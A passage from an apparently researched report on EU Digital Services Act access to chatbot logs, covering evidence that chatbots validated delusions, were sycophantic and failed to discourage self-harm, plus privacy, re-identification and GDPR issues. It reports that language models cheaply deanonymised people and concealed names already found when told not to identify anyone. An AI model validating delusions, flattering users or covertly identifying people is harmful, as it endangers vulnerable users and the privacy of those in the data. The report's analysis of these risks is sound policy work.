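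The same logs do allow a better test of whether conversation length matters. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations and had newer models reply to the users' messages. When 350 earlier messages were added to the excerpts, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Since the user's latest message was the same, the longer history probably caused much of the difference. However, that history contained another chatbot's replies, and a newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point.

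Older conversations can matter too, because they can reveal risks that a single conversation doesn't show. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella built a health profile of each donor from earlier chats and used it to re-rate 5,657 conversations. The share in the high-risk band rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe on their own turned out to be unsafe for that particular person. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because fasting or lifting weights can be harmless for one person and dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

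Company summaries currently miss them too. Sharma and colleagues write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts", so even researchers at Anthropic could not follow a user from one chat to the next. If the woman in Galway started a new chat every night, Clio would treat each one as a separate conversation, and perhaps none would look severe on its own.

Reports from people who were harmed cover longer periods but leave the cause uncertain. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is based on 185 such reports from people who had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months. In almost half, the chatbot had validated a delusion. The harm most often began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic. But the number of users was also growing,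 which alone could explain why more cases began then. A random sample of conversations from before and after April could show whether ChatGPT had begun to validate delusions more often.

Other researchers have only limited access to the best donated data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which uses the same donations as the health study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they will not publish the conversations because readers might identify the donors. Academics may apply for part of the text for a stated purpose, under an agreement that the university reviews. This arrangement is much like Article 40 on a small scale, except that every user has consented.

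### Whether a safeguard worked

Simulated users are most useful for showing what causes a chatbot to respond well or badly. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios about teenagers in distress and then changed one thing at a time, such as how much the simulated teenager revealed, whether they accepted an offer of help, or how they reacted when the chatbot refused a request. Logs can't provide such a clean comparison, because real teenagers who reveal more also differ in other ways. Simulation also avoids putting real teenagers at risk.

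Simulated users are hard to make realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated messages with real ones and found that the simulated users wrote more, made fewer mistakes and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback. They were easier to satisfy, so a chatbot could pass a test with them and still fail with real people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users with five kinds of vulnerability, but cautioned that the simulated users were not calibrated to real patients. Clinicians can judge whether a simulated conversation sounds real, but *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that they may be comparing it with talk therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot.

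Real logs would improve the simulations. Researchers could train simulated users on real messages or base them on real histories. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) took the second approach, building characters from donated chats and inventing a crisis for each to test whether a chatbot would follow up on it later. The donors did not have to go through a crisis for the test.

Standard test sets are less useful for this kind of harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 questions involving suicidal thoughts in the health tests it examined, or 0.39% of the total. That share is higher than in real use, where OpenAI found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. But only nine of the 73 questions came from tests based on conversation, which is too few to measure how a chatbot handles someone in crisis.

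Testers also have to use the product that the public uses. Many test through the API, the interface for software developers, because it is easier to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models both ways and found that GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times more often in the ChatGPT app than through the API. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did slightly worse. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes the same objection to standard tests generally. Testers can solve this problem without logs by using the app, but a new test account lacks a real user's history.

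Replaying real conversations to a new model supplies some of that history, but it can exaggerate progress. In *DelusionEval*, the original chatbot replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time. When the researchers gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure was 50.3%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model had improved, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Some of that improvement may also be due to selection, because Anthropic tested the new model on conversations that had gone wrong with earlier ones.

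OpenAI reduces this problem by replaying a broad sample of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million of them to forecast how often new models would misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the forecast had the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts. The paper reports only overall rates. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), also from OpenAI, explores whether outsiders could use WildChat for the same purpose. Even if WildChat gives similar averages, its conversations are too short to show how well a safeguard works after several hundred messages.

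None of these tests shows whether a safeguard worked for the people who used it. OpenAI says its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. It does not give the starting rate, so the share of bad replies could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also chose the definition of a bad reply. Using donated logs, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that high-risk health replies became more common with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's covers mental health emergencies and theirs covers health advice in general. But researchers needed the donated logs to show that newer models were not safer in every area.

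### Which questions need the text

Counts are enough for some questions, and others don't need the company's logs at all.

| Question | Least data that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Would a chatbot respond better if a teenager revealed more? | None; simulated users in the real app |
| Do users of one model trigger more crisis messages than users of another? | Counts by model and date |
| How common is a known harm? | Counts, plus the text of a sample to measure the classifier's errors |
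| Did a safeguard reduce harmful replies? | Counts from before and after, plus the text of a sample from each period |
| What harms has nobody thought to count? | The text of a random sample |
| How does a delusion develop over several weeks? | The linked conversations of a smaller number of people |

Counts work best for events that the company's system records exactly, such as displaying a helpline number. They can also show whether a harm is increasing, if the classifier that detects it and its error rates stay the same. Once the company changes the classifier, or users start to phrase things differently, somebody has to read a new sample of conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

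For most studies of how common a harm is, outside researchers could run their own classifier on a large set of logs inside a secure processing environment and read only a small sample of the results. They would choose the categories and check the errors themselves, which no company summary now allows. Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies show that automated analysis of a million conversations is practical. A coordinator could approve access to counts from very many users and text from perhaps a thousand, and require researchers to explain any request for more.

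Linked histories are the hardest to replace and reveal the most about each person. Researchers should start with donated histories, since they learned a great deal about how delusions develop from the 19 logs that users or their families agreed to share. The Ghent team could learn from such logs what to look for. It would still need some conversations from OpenAI to find out how often ChatGPT agrees with deluded users who would never volunteer, and whether it treats other people the same way.

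## Whether users' privacy can be protected

The Ghent team would have to read some conversations without asking the people who wrote them, and Article 40 leaves it to the coordinator to protect those people. The usual safeguards work well on tables of numbers but less well on conversations, where almost any sentence can help identify the writer.

### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters had traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for local tradespeople, house sales in her neighbourhood and people who shared her surname. No single search would have identified her, but the combination did. Others had already copied the file by the time AOL withdrew it.

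Chatbot users write whole sentences, so they reveal more. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from the public WildChat collection, whose makers had already used software to remove personal details. A commercial detector still flagged something as personal in more than 70% of the queries, including a real passport number. The 70% figure overstates the danger, because some of the names probably belonged to fictional characters and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses.

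Many of the personal details concerned other people. Users pasted in work emails that named colleagues, and someone drafting a recommendation letter included the student's marks. Nearly half of the translation requests contained personal details, probably because people paste in whole letters or messages. Almost 15% of queries also touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that detectors miss because the text contains no name or number for them to find.

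Zhao and colleagues, who made WildChat, wrote that it was not feasible to trace any conversation back to a user because they had released only scrambled IP addresses and a rough location. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), they removed more information after Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted them. *WildFeedback* (2024) points out that the scrambled addresses, together with browser details, could still let researchers work out which conversations came from the same person. Each extra conversation adds clues to that person's identity.

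The clues in a complete chat history can together reveal personal details, even after the messages that state them are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports that a language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users. A quarter of those messages were about work or education, about 4% were about physical health, and 2% contained identifiers. The researchers then removed every message in which users had stated details such as their age, gender or religion, and asked the model to infer those details from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

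These scores are less alarming than they look. Most Brazilians, for example, can be recognized because they write in Portuguese. The model misclassified nearly half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it did not put anyone over 45 in the right age group. Knowing that a user is a Brazilian woman does not identify her, though it narrows the list of people she could be.

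Language models can now identify people from text even after direct identifiers have been removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most. In a test on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, the model apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists, although nobody could confirm the matches for certain.

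Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews in the same collection and matched 43, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to ordinary text than the Hacker News result, but the interviews were about work, which leaves more traces online than illness does. A web search would find little about the woman in Galway, but her neighbours, her employer or a former partner would recognise her much more easily. None of these studies tested whether people who know a user could recognise them.

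Wen and Li also tested the usual remedy, which is to have software mask names, places and organisations. They generated interviews based on real people with public profiles and took 143 in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had named the right person. After masking, at least one set-up still named the right person in 122 of them (85.3%). The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the identifying details were mostly in ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and a date. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, but at least one set-up still named the right person in 99 of the 143. Some models' responses described the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

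Everyone in that test had talked about themselves online, so the percentages do not apply to the general public. The low cost is more worrying, because a newspaper once needed reporters to find one AOL user, whereas anyone with a few dollars can now use a model to try to identify someone.

### What the law allows

The GDPR permits research under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to use personal data without the users' consent. Recitals 15 and 30 of the delegated act set out the legal grounds the European Commission expects platforms and researchers to use.

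| | OpenAI, supplying the logs | Researchers, using the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Legal obligation | A task in the public interest, or legitimate interests |
| Special-category data | Substantial public interest | Substantial public interest, or scientific research |

*PETLP* (Vrakas et al., 2025), a guide for researchers who use social media data, explains that a university with a legal mandate to do research can rely on the public interest, while a private body has to rely on its legitimate interests and document why they outweigh the interests of the people in the data. A children's charity with a research team would therefore have more paperwork than the Ghent team.

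OpenAI's legal ground for handing over health data is the most open to challenge. According to Recital 30, the delegated act itself meets the GDPR's condition on substantial public interest. But that condition requires a law with "suitable and specific" safeguards, and the delegated act leaves the coordinator to set most safeguards case by case. A user could argue in court that this is not specific enough. The Commission could reply that no fixed list of safeguards would suit both data on advertising prices and messages about suicide. That reply would be much stronger if the coordinator had set strict terms for the project.

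The stricter rules for special-category data probably cover more than conversations that mention an illness. Oh and colleagues read recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice to mean that the rules apply whenever a protected characteristic could be inferred, whether or not the inference is accurate. Zaman and Garimella's model scored 0.71 when it guessed the religion of 212 Indian users from their ChatGPT histories. A team that wants a random sample of ordinary chats should therefore treat the whole sample as special-category data.

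#### Coded data

Replacing account names with codes does not by itself take the logs outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU agency had given the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises the ruling as saying that such data can be personal data in certain circumstances. This depends mainly on whether the recipient could realistically identify anyone.

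Searching with a language model is a realistic and cheap way to identify people from their chat logs. The Ghent team could argue that it has no such means if it works in a secure environment without internet access. If the court accepted that argument, the people whose data had the best technical protection would have the fewest legal rights over it. This is a good reason for the coordinator to require GDPR compliance regardless.

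In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a test of this kind to the GDPR, so that the same file could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Member states' governments rejected the idea and deleted it from their May draft, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft had also dropped a proposed definition of scientific research. That definition might have helped coordinators decide on borderline applicants. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, and divisions in its largest party group have interrupted the Parliament's talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

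#### Minors and people who never used the chatbot

Researchers have to protect minors but may not know which users are minors. ChatGPT accounts contain a date of birth, but a 14-year-old can enter a false one. Guessing age from the text is unreliable. Zaman and Garimella's model inferred age less accurately than any other characteristic it inferred, and all their participants were adults. Data protection authorities also discourage platforms from permanently recording a user's estimated age just to comply with the DSA's rules on minors. A coordinator could reasonably require researchers to treat every conversation as if a child might have written it.

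The people users mention are even harder to protect. Dr Byrne did not choose to appear in the Galway conversation and has no setting to change. The GDPR gives him the same rights as the woman who named him, including the right to know who has his data, but he has no way of learning that the conversation exists.

#### Telling people and letting them object

Under the GDPR, OpenAI must tell its users what kinds of recipient may get their data. In the 2025 ruling on coded data, the court judged this duty from the sender's side, so OpenAI would have to mention vetted researchers even if the researchers could not identify anyone. Researchers who get data from a company would normally have to inform each person within a month, but Article 14 exempts research where that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Ghent team would have only codes, and finding the people behind them to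 inform them would undermine the privacy the codes are meant to protect. Users would therefore have to learn about the project from OpenAI's privacy policy or the Commission's portal.

Few people will read the policy. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the terms of six chatbot services including ChatGPT, cites a long line of research showing that consumers do not read such documents or understand them well. A short notice inside ChatGPT would reach many more users than another paragraph in the policy.

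The right to object is weak too. It does not apply when the law requires a company to process data, so the woman in Galway could not use it to stop OpenAI from supplying her conversation. She could object to the researchers using the conversation, unless they need it for a task in the public interest, which is the legal ground a university would normally rely on. She would also have to know that her conversation was in the sample.

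#### What the authorities have said

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has not yet explained how the GDPR applies to Article 40. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, have sections on advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access. The EDPB acknowledged in its report on the public consultation that respondents had noticed the gap, and promised to deal with researchers' access separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions, gave its opinion on the delegated act in December 2024, about 21 months before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

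The guidelines still help in one respect, since they call for DSA regulators and data protection authorities to consult each other when one examines conduct that the other supervises. The delegated act allows Coimisiún na Meán to consult but does not require it to. Coimisiún na Meán would be unwise not to consult the Data Protection Commission on the first request for private conversations, as the latter would have to handle the complaints if something went wrong.

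### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the Ghent team asks for a month of Dutch-language conversations about self-harm, to see whether ChatGPT tells people where to get help. In one invented conversation, a 16-year-old in Hasselt writes that he has started hurting himself again since police arrested his father, a judge, in March. He says his sister Lotte has seen the marks, and he asks ChatGPT not to tell anyone.

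**Minimisation.** OpenAI leaves out the account, payment and device fields and any uploads, and gives the month of each message instead of the minute. A classifier searches the conversations, and the team opens only a random sample of those it flags. This is the most valuable layer because nobody on the team reads the great majority of conversations. It doesn't protect the boy if his conversation is in the sample. The team could ask for only the message about self-harm and ChatGPT's reply, without the part about his father. But longer histories made chatbots fail more often in Moore and colleagues' tests, so a team that saw only that exchange might miss the cause of a bad reply.

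**Pseudonymisation** replaces the boy's account with a code, and software masks "Lotte" and "Hasselt". A reader can no longer look him up by name, and if OpenAI uses new codes for every project, two teams cannot use the codes to combine what they know about him. But the conversation still mentions that his father is a judge who was arrested. Few judges can have been arrested in Flanders in any one March, and the newspapers would have named them. Masking the father's job as well would make the boy much harder to find, but it would also hide why he is distressed, which the team may need to know to assess whether ChatGPT's answer was sensible.

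In a **secure environment**, the team cannot take a copy of the conversation, so a stolen laptop or a hacked university server would not expose it. If the coordinator also bans internet access inside the environment, nobody can give the transcript to a model that searches the web. Some risk remains, because three of the models that Wen and Li tested named 15% to 28% of the people in the full set of interviews without searching, using what they had learned in training. The boy has no public profile, but a model might identify him through his father, who does. A researcher could also remember reading about an arrested judge and search for him at home.

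The operator's access logs show which researcher opened a conversation and when, which discourages browsing out of curiosity and helps investigators trace leaks. They cannot show whom a researcher recognised or what the researcher typed into a personal phone. If the team uses a language model, the logs should also cover the model's activity, because its final answers may not reveal that it has identified someone. Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, and in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results.

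**Output checks.** A person outside the team reviews everything before it leaves the environment and removes quotations and very small counts. This should keep the boy out of the published article. The review requires care because tables that look harmless separately can reveal a person when combined. If one table shows 12 users in his province and another shows 11 adults there, readers can work out that exactly one is a minor. The delegated act does not name output checks. The operator's duty to minimise unauthorised copying and removal arguably covers them, but the coordinator should spell them out in the reasoned request.

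Even with all five layers of protection, a researcher in Ghent still reads what a boy asked a chatbot to keep secret. She probably doesn't know him, but Flanders is small and she might know his family. OpenAI could reduce that risk by excluding users from the areas where the researchers live and work, which would affect the study little.

The safeguards also prevent the team from contacting the boy if he seems to be in serious danger, because only OpenAI can connect the code to an account. The conversation may also be months old by the time the team reads it. The reasoned request should specify whether the researchers may alert OpenAI and what OpenAI would then have to do. Otherwise, whichever researcher is reading the conversation will have to decide.

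### Why noise protects a count but not a reader

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, but only for some kinds of result. It requires that adding or removing any one person's record should make little difference to the chance of any particular result:

chance of a result with her record ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without her record

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with a smaller ε protecting people better. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with a person's record as without it, or more than about 2.72 times as likely without it as with it.

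Suppose each of a million users has one yes-or-no record of whether their chats that week showed signs of suicidal planning, and 1,500 of the records say yes. The system adds a random number to that count and publishes the sum. The number is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a sharper peak, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published figure has a 95% chance of falling between 1,497 and 1,503. An error of 3 hardly matters when the classifier that produced the records may itself make thousands of mistakes.

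The protection for each person is strong. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular employee is among the 1,500. After seeing the published count, the employer could reasonably raise that to 2.7% at most, even if they knew everyone else's record.

The guarantee has limits that would affect the Ghent team:

- The noise ruins small counts. If four teenagers in one province showed signs of planning suicide, the published figure could easily be one or seven.
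- Every new count uses up some of the protection. To publish 100 counts at a total ε of 1, the system would have to give each count an ε of 0.01, and the error would usually be up to 300 instead of 3.
- Each user must have only one record. If the system counted conversations and one person could have 200 of them, it would need 200 times as much noise to hide that person.

A system that lets researchers read conversations cannot meet the guarantee. Suppose it has some chance, p, of showing a researcher the Galway conversation. The guarantee then requires a chance of at least p ÷ 2.72 that it would show exactly the same text if the woman had never used ChatGPT. But without her there would be no such text to show, so that chance is zero, and p must be zero too. Adding more noise does not help, because a researcher would learn almost nothing about her from any text noisy enough to meet the guarantee.

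A company could instead train a model under differential privacy and use it to generate artificial conversations that resemble the real ones. Researchers could use these to practise or to test their software. But the model could learn almost nothing that only one user had written, so the artificial conversations might omit a new kind of harm that had appeared in only a few people's chats.

Coordinators could use differential privacy for everything a team publishes and for most of the counts it needs during its research. The text of the conversations can be protected only by limiting how many people read it and how much they read, and by holding them responsible for what they do with it.

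### Consent, opting out and confiding less

The recitals do not list consent among the researchers' legal grounds, but a team could still use donated conversations without Article 40. Even then, the boy in Hasselt could not consent for his father or sister. Research on minors also usually needs a parent's permission, and a teenager who hides his self-harm from his parents is unlikely to ask them for it.

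Letting users opt out would distort the research much less than relying on volunteers. If 5% of users opted out and were three times as likely as everyone else to have harmful conversations, the rate among the remaining 95% would be about 9% lower than the rate for all users, which is a tolerable error for most purposes. With volunteers, nearly all users would be missing from the data, and nobody would know how they differed from those who took part.

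The GDPR does not give users this opt-out, but the coordinator could probably create one, because it must consider users' interests when it sets the terms of access. It could tell OpenAI to leave out anyone who has switched off a clearly labelled research setting. The coordinator should write the label itself, because a company that dislikes outside scrutiny could remove most of the sample by asking "Do you want strangers to read your private chats?"

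Nicholas worried that outside access would make users stop confiding in chatbots, and an opt-out might also reduce that risk. If people in distress censored themselves because researchers might be reading, the research would hurt the people it is meant to help. The evidence on whether users would censor themselves is indirect and mixed.

WildChat's users had agreed that others could see their conversations, and they still wrote about their sex lives, their drug use and their parents' divorce. However, Mireshghallah and colleagues say the free service may have attracted people with more sensitive or forbidden requests, so WildChat cannot show what the average user would hold back. In the donated chat histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, personal messages were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. This suggests that people do not become warier with experience, although these users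 did not expect anyone else to read their messages when they wrote them.

Many people may confide freely because they don't know who can already see what they write. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots from the United States in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address. Vetted researchers would see far fewer people's chats under far stricter rules. But their access would have to be announced, and users might react more strongly to that notice than to trackers they have never heard of.

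OpenAI could measure, without anyone reading a conversation, whether users mention their health less once they know about vetted researchers. Article 40 research concerns risks in the EU, so users elsewhere could serve as a comparison group. The company could publish counts of how often each group mentions health before and after it notifies EU users, with random noise added to protect privacy. If the EU count fell and the other did not, the notice would be the likely cause, and the coordinator would have a reason to restrict reading further or to rely more on donated conversations.

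## What Article 40 applications have produced so far

Coordinators had not approved any vetted researchers by 16 September 2026, almost eleven months after the application portal opened on 28 October 2025. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, said this at a conference in Hamburg that day, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns (2026). If a coordinator has approved an application since then, the portal should show a summary of the data.

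No application had yet been approved, so no company had received a reasoned request, which would have required it to hand over data or object. The regime's power to compel companies therefore remains untested.

### Few applications and slow decisions

Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. Their topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

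Researchers had planned to send many more applications. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of these, 103 expected to apply within a year of the opening. They expected to send 602 applications in total, including 448 in the first six months. In nearly seven months, researchers worldwide sent about a ninth of that number.

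The survey was not a reliable forecast. It spread through research networks, so it probably reached the keenest people, and respondents could announce a plan without committing to it. Their answers also suggest why many plans were not carried out. A fifth of respondents had no funding, and another fifth said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. The most common barrier was funding, which 58% named. About 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying these companies.

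None of the 49 applications had been approved when Weller spoke, and the small number of applications does not explain this. A coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide, so even an application filed on 19 May was due for a decision by about 10 September, six days before Weller spoke. Unless all 49 had been refused or withdrawn, some decisions were late or coordinators had extended the deadline. Bruns describes several rounds of exchanges with applicants before a coordinator considers approval.

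After Coimisiún na Meán published guidance for applicants in February 2026, the Irish law firm Matheson wrote that it knew of one refusal and no reasoned requests. The applicants in one refused case have published a detailed account.

### The refused TikTok application

A team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, including Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, wanted to know whether paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, says the team applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The decision fell to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It refused the application on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit.

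The application failed on five of the seven conditions, according to the applicants, whose account is the only one available. None of the five reasons would rule out a request for chatbot logs, but two would be much harder to overcome.

Although the applicants worked full time at universities, they failed the affiliation condition because they submitted documents in a language that Coimisiún na Meán does not accept. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover an application made in the Netherlands, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion and the decision fell under Irish law. The Ghent team could avoid the same mistake by translating any Dutch employment contracts before applying through Belgium.

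**Commercial independence.** Coimisiún na Meán wanted the team to explain more fully how it was independent of commercial interests. Researchers who study chatbots may have more to explain, since AI companies give grants to academics and a psychiatrist might advise a firm that sells a mental health app. The Ghent team should declare every such tie, including free use of OpenAI's models, and explain why it doesn't affect the project. Most academic teams should be able to meet this condition, but someone with a direct stake in a competing chatbot probably could not.

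**Security and confidentiality.** The team's data plans followed standards that had been good enough for its successful grant applications but were not good enough here, even though much of the TikTok content it wanted was already public. Private conversations about illness or suicide would need far stronger protection. Weller's list of hurdles includes two international information security standards, ISO 27001 and 27002, which many university departments would struggle to meet on their own.

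The survey suggests that researchers did not expect this. Two-thirds thought API access would suit their research, and 61% wanted the data sent securely to their own organisation's servers. Only a third expected to use a secure processing environment run by the platform, and the same share expected to use one run by a third party. Only 39% said they had access to such an environment. A team seeking chatbot logs should arrange one before it applies, because a promise to store the conversations carefully on a university server would probably not be enough.

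**Data and time frames.** According to Coimisiún na Meán, the team did not adequately justify the data it requested or the period it wanted covered. The request included posts with certain hashtags, content from specific accounts, posts that users had reported, records of reshares outside TikTok, and internal guidelines for enforcing the platform's rules. Some of the posts were public, but TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply them. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants to check first whether public access would meet their needs, so including public posts may have made the request harder to justify, although the applicants do not say so.

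This condition would be at least as difficult to meet for chatbot logs. The Ghent team could not ask for several years of conversations and decide later what to do with them. It would do better to ask for one month of conversations and to give separate justifications for the sample it would read and the ordinary conversations it needed for comparison.

The team did not explain clearly enough what it would publish and what it would withhold to protect personal data. The Ghent team could probably meet this condition by promising output checks and no quotations, but readers would then have to trust its judgement of conversations they could not see.

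By elimination, the team seems to have met the requirements on funding disclosure and research purpose. The second is encouraging, because whether a project concerns a systemic risk is the most open-ended question in the assessment. The Commission had helped the team by opening an investigation in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of election risks. The Ghent team could cite OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

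Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of the result. Although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on Article 40 hosted by the European Research Council, they treated the application like a grant proposal, which other academics would judge. They were asking an authority for a legal order that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. If several universities take part, they may also need a contract on who is liable for a data breach.

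They also think they applied too soon, partly because they wanted to test the system. On 20 February, the day after the refusal, MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that Coimisiún na Meán had published guidance on the criteria, security and proportionality. The first applicants for ChatGPT's logs will be able to use this guidance.

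### The request about Google's AI Overviews

In the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the request that comes closest to a study of chatbot answers. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that it wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI-written summary. If people stop visiting news sites, those sites may lose the income they need to produce reliable information.

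AlgorithmWatch had already tried testing from outside. In September 2025, its researchers found several AI Overviews that still listed Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. In later tests, searches about politics produced fewer overviews. The group could not tell whether Google had reacted to a complaint from media organisations and non-profits or changed the product for another reason. No number of test searches could show what millions of real users did after reading a summary.

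The request went to Germany's regulator for an initial assessment. On 4 September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access for this research. That is probably a mistake, because Weller said twelve days later that coordinators had approved nobody, and in its press release AlgorithmWatch describes only a request that regulators still had to assess. Weller's statement comes second-hand from Bruns's notes on a talk, but her institute advises applicants, so she would have had good reason to mention the first approval. Most likely, AlgorithmWatch had applied but still had no access in mid-September.

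Even an approval would be a limited precedent for chatbot logs. It would show that researchers can use Article 40 to study AI-written answers inside a designated search engine, and that a non-profit outside academia can qualify as a research organisation. But AlgorithmWatch mainly asks about numbers of visits, which Google could supply as totals, so a coordinator could approve the request without deciding whether anyone may read what a person typed.

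AlgorithmWatch had made an earlier request about chatbots themselves, asking for data on their use before the 2024 European Parliament elections. It made the request on 17 February 2024, when vetted access was supposed to begin, but the Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act. The procedure began 20 months later, well after the elections.

Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (*Regulating pressing systemic risks*, 2025) met the same obstacle between March and June 2024, when they asked the coordinators of all 27 member states for data on how platforms moderate illegal content. They obtained no meaningful data. One authority refused to consider a request because it was not in the national language, the same kind of problem that later affected the TikTok applicants. These requests show how unprepared the authorities were in 2024, but they are weak evidence about the present regime because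 the detailed rules did not yet exist.

### What the catalogues tell applicants

Weak data catalogues make it harder for applicants to justify the data they want. Weller calls the catalogues that companies have published so far "underdeveloped and highly superficial". LK Seiling and Sophia Graf of the DSA40 Collaboratory, a Berlin project that tracks researchers' applications, made a similar complaint in March. According to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), they suggested a standard format for all catalogues. GESIS has been preparing a public monitor to compare the catalogues.

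Vague descriptions of a company's data occasionally help applicants. Annabell found that the fashion retailer Shein describes much of its data only as "data on" some subject, which may let researchers argue that the phrase covers a wide range of records. But applicants who rely on such a phrase still have to guess which fields exist and convince a coordinator that the project needs them.

Data can be incomplete even when a platform supplies the right fields. *Little mentioning, moderate attention, great relevance*, a study of the DSA's texts and 242 responses to two Commission consultations, found that the official documents barely mention data quality, and that it was academics and non-profits who raised it. The concern comes from experience with public data, where researchers repeatedly found gaps when they compared platforms' official tools with data they had scraped themselves.

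Missing data would be particularly hard to spot in chatbot logs. A researcher can check a set of public TikTok posts against the app, but nobody outside OpenAI can look up a private conversation that should have been in a sample. A coordinator could ask OpenAI to document how it drew the sample and how many conversations it excluded at each step. If some people who donated their chats agreed, the coordinator could also check whether OpenAI's extract contained those conversations.

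### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has enforced researchers' access to public data, but it has not yet had a case in which it could penalise a platform for refusing vetted access. It reports that it has opened several proceedings over public data, accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, and issued its first non-compliance decision and fine to X. Only part of the €120 million fine concerned researchers, because it also covered the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark and the platform's lack of advertising transparency, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026).

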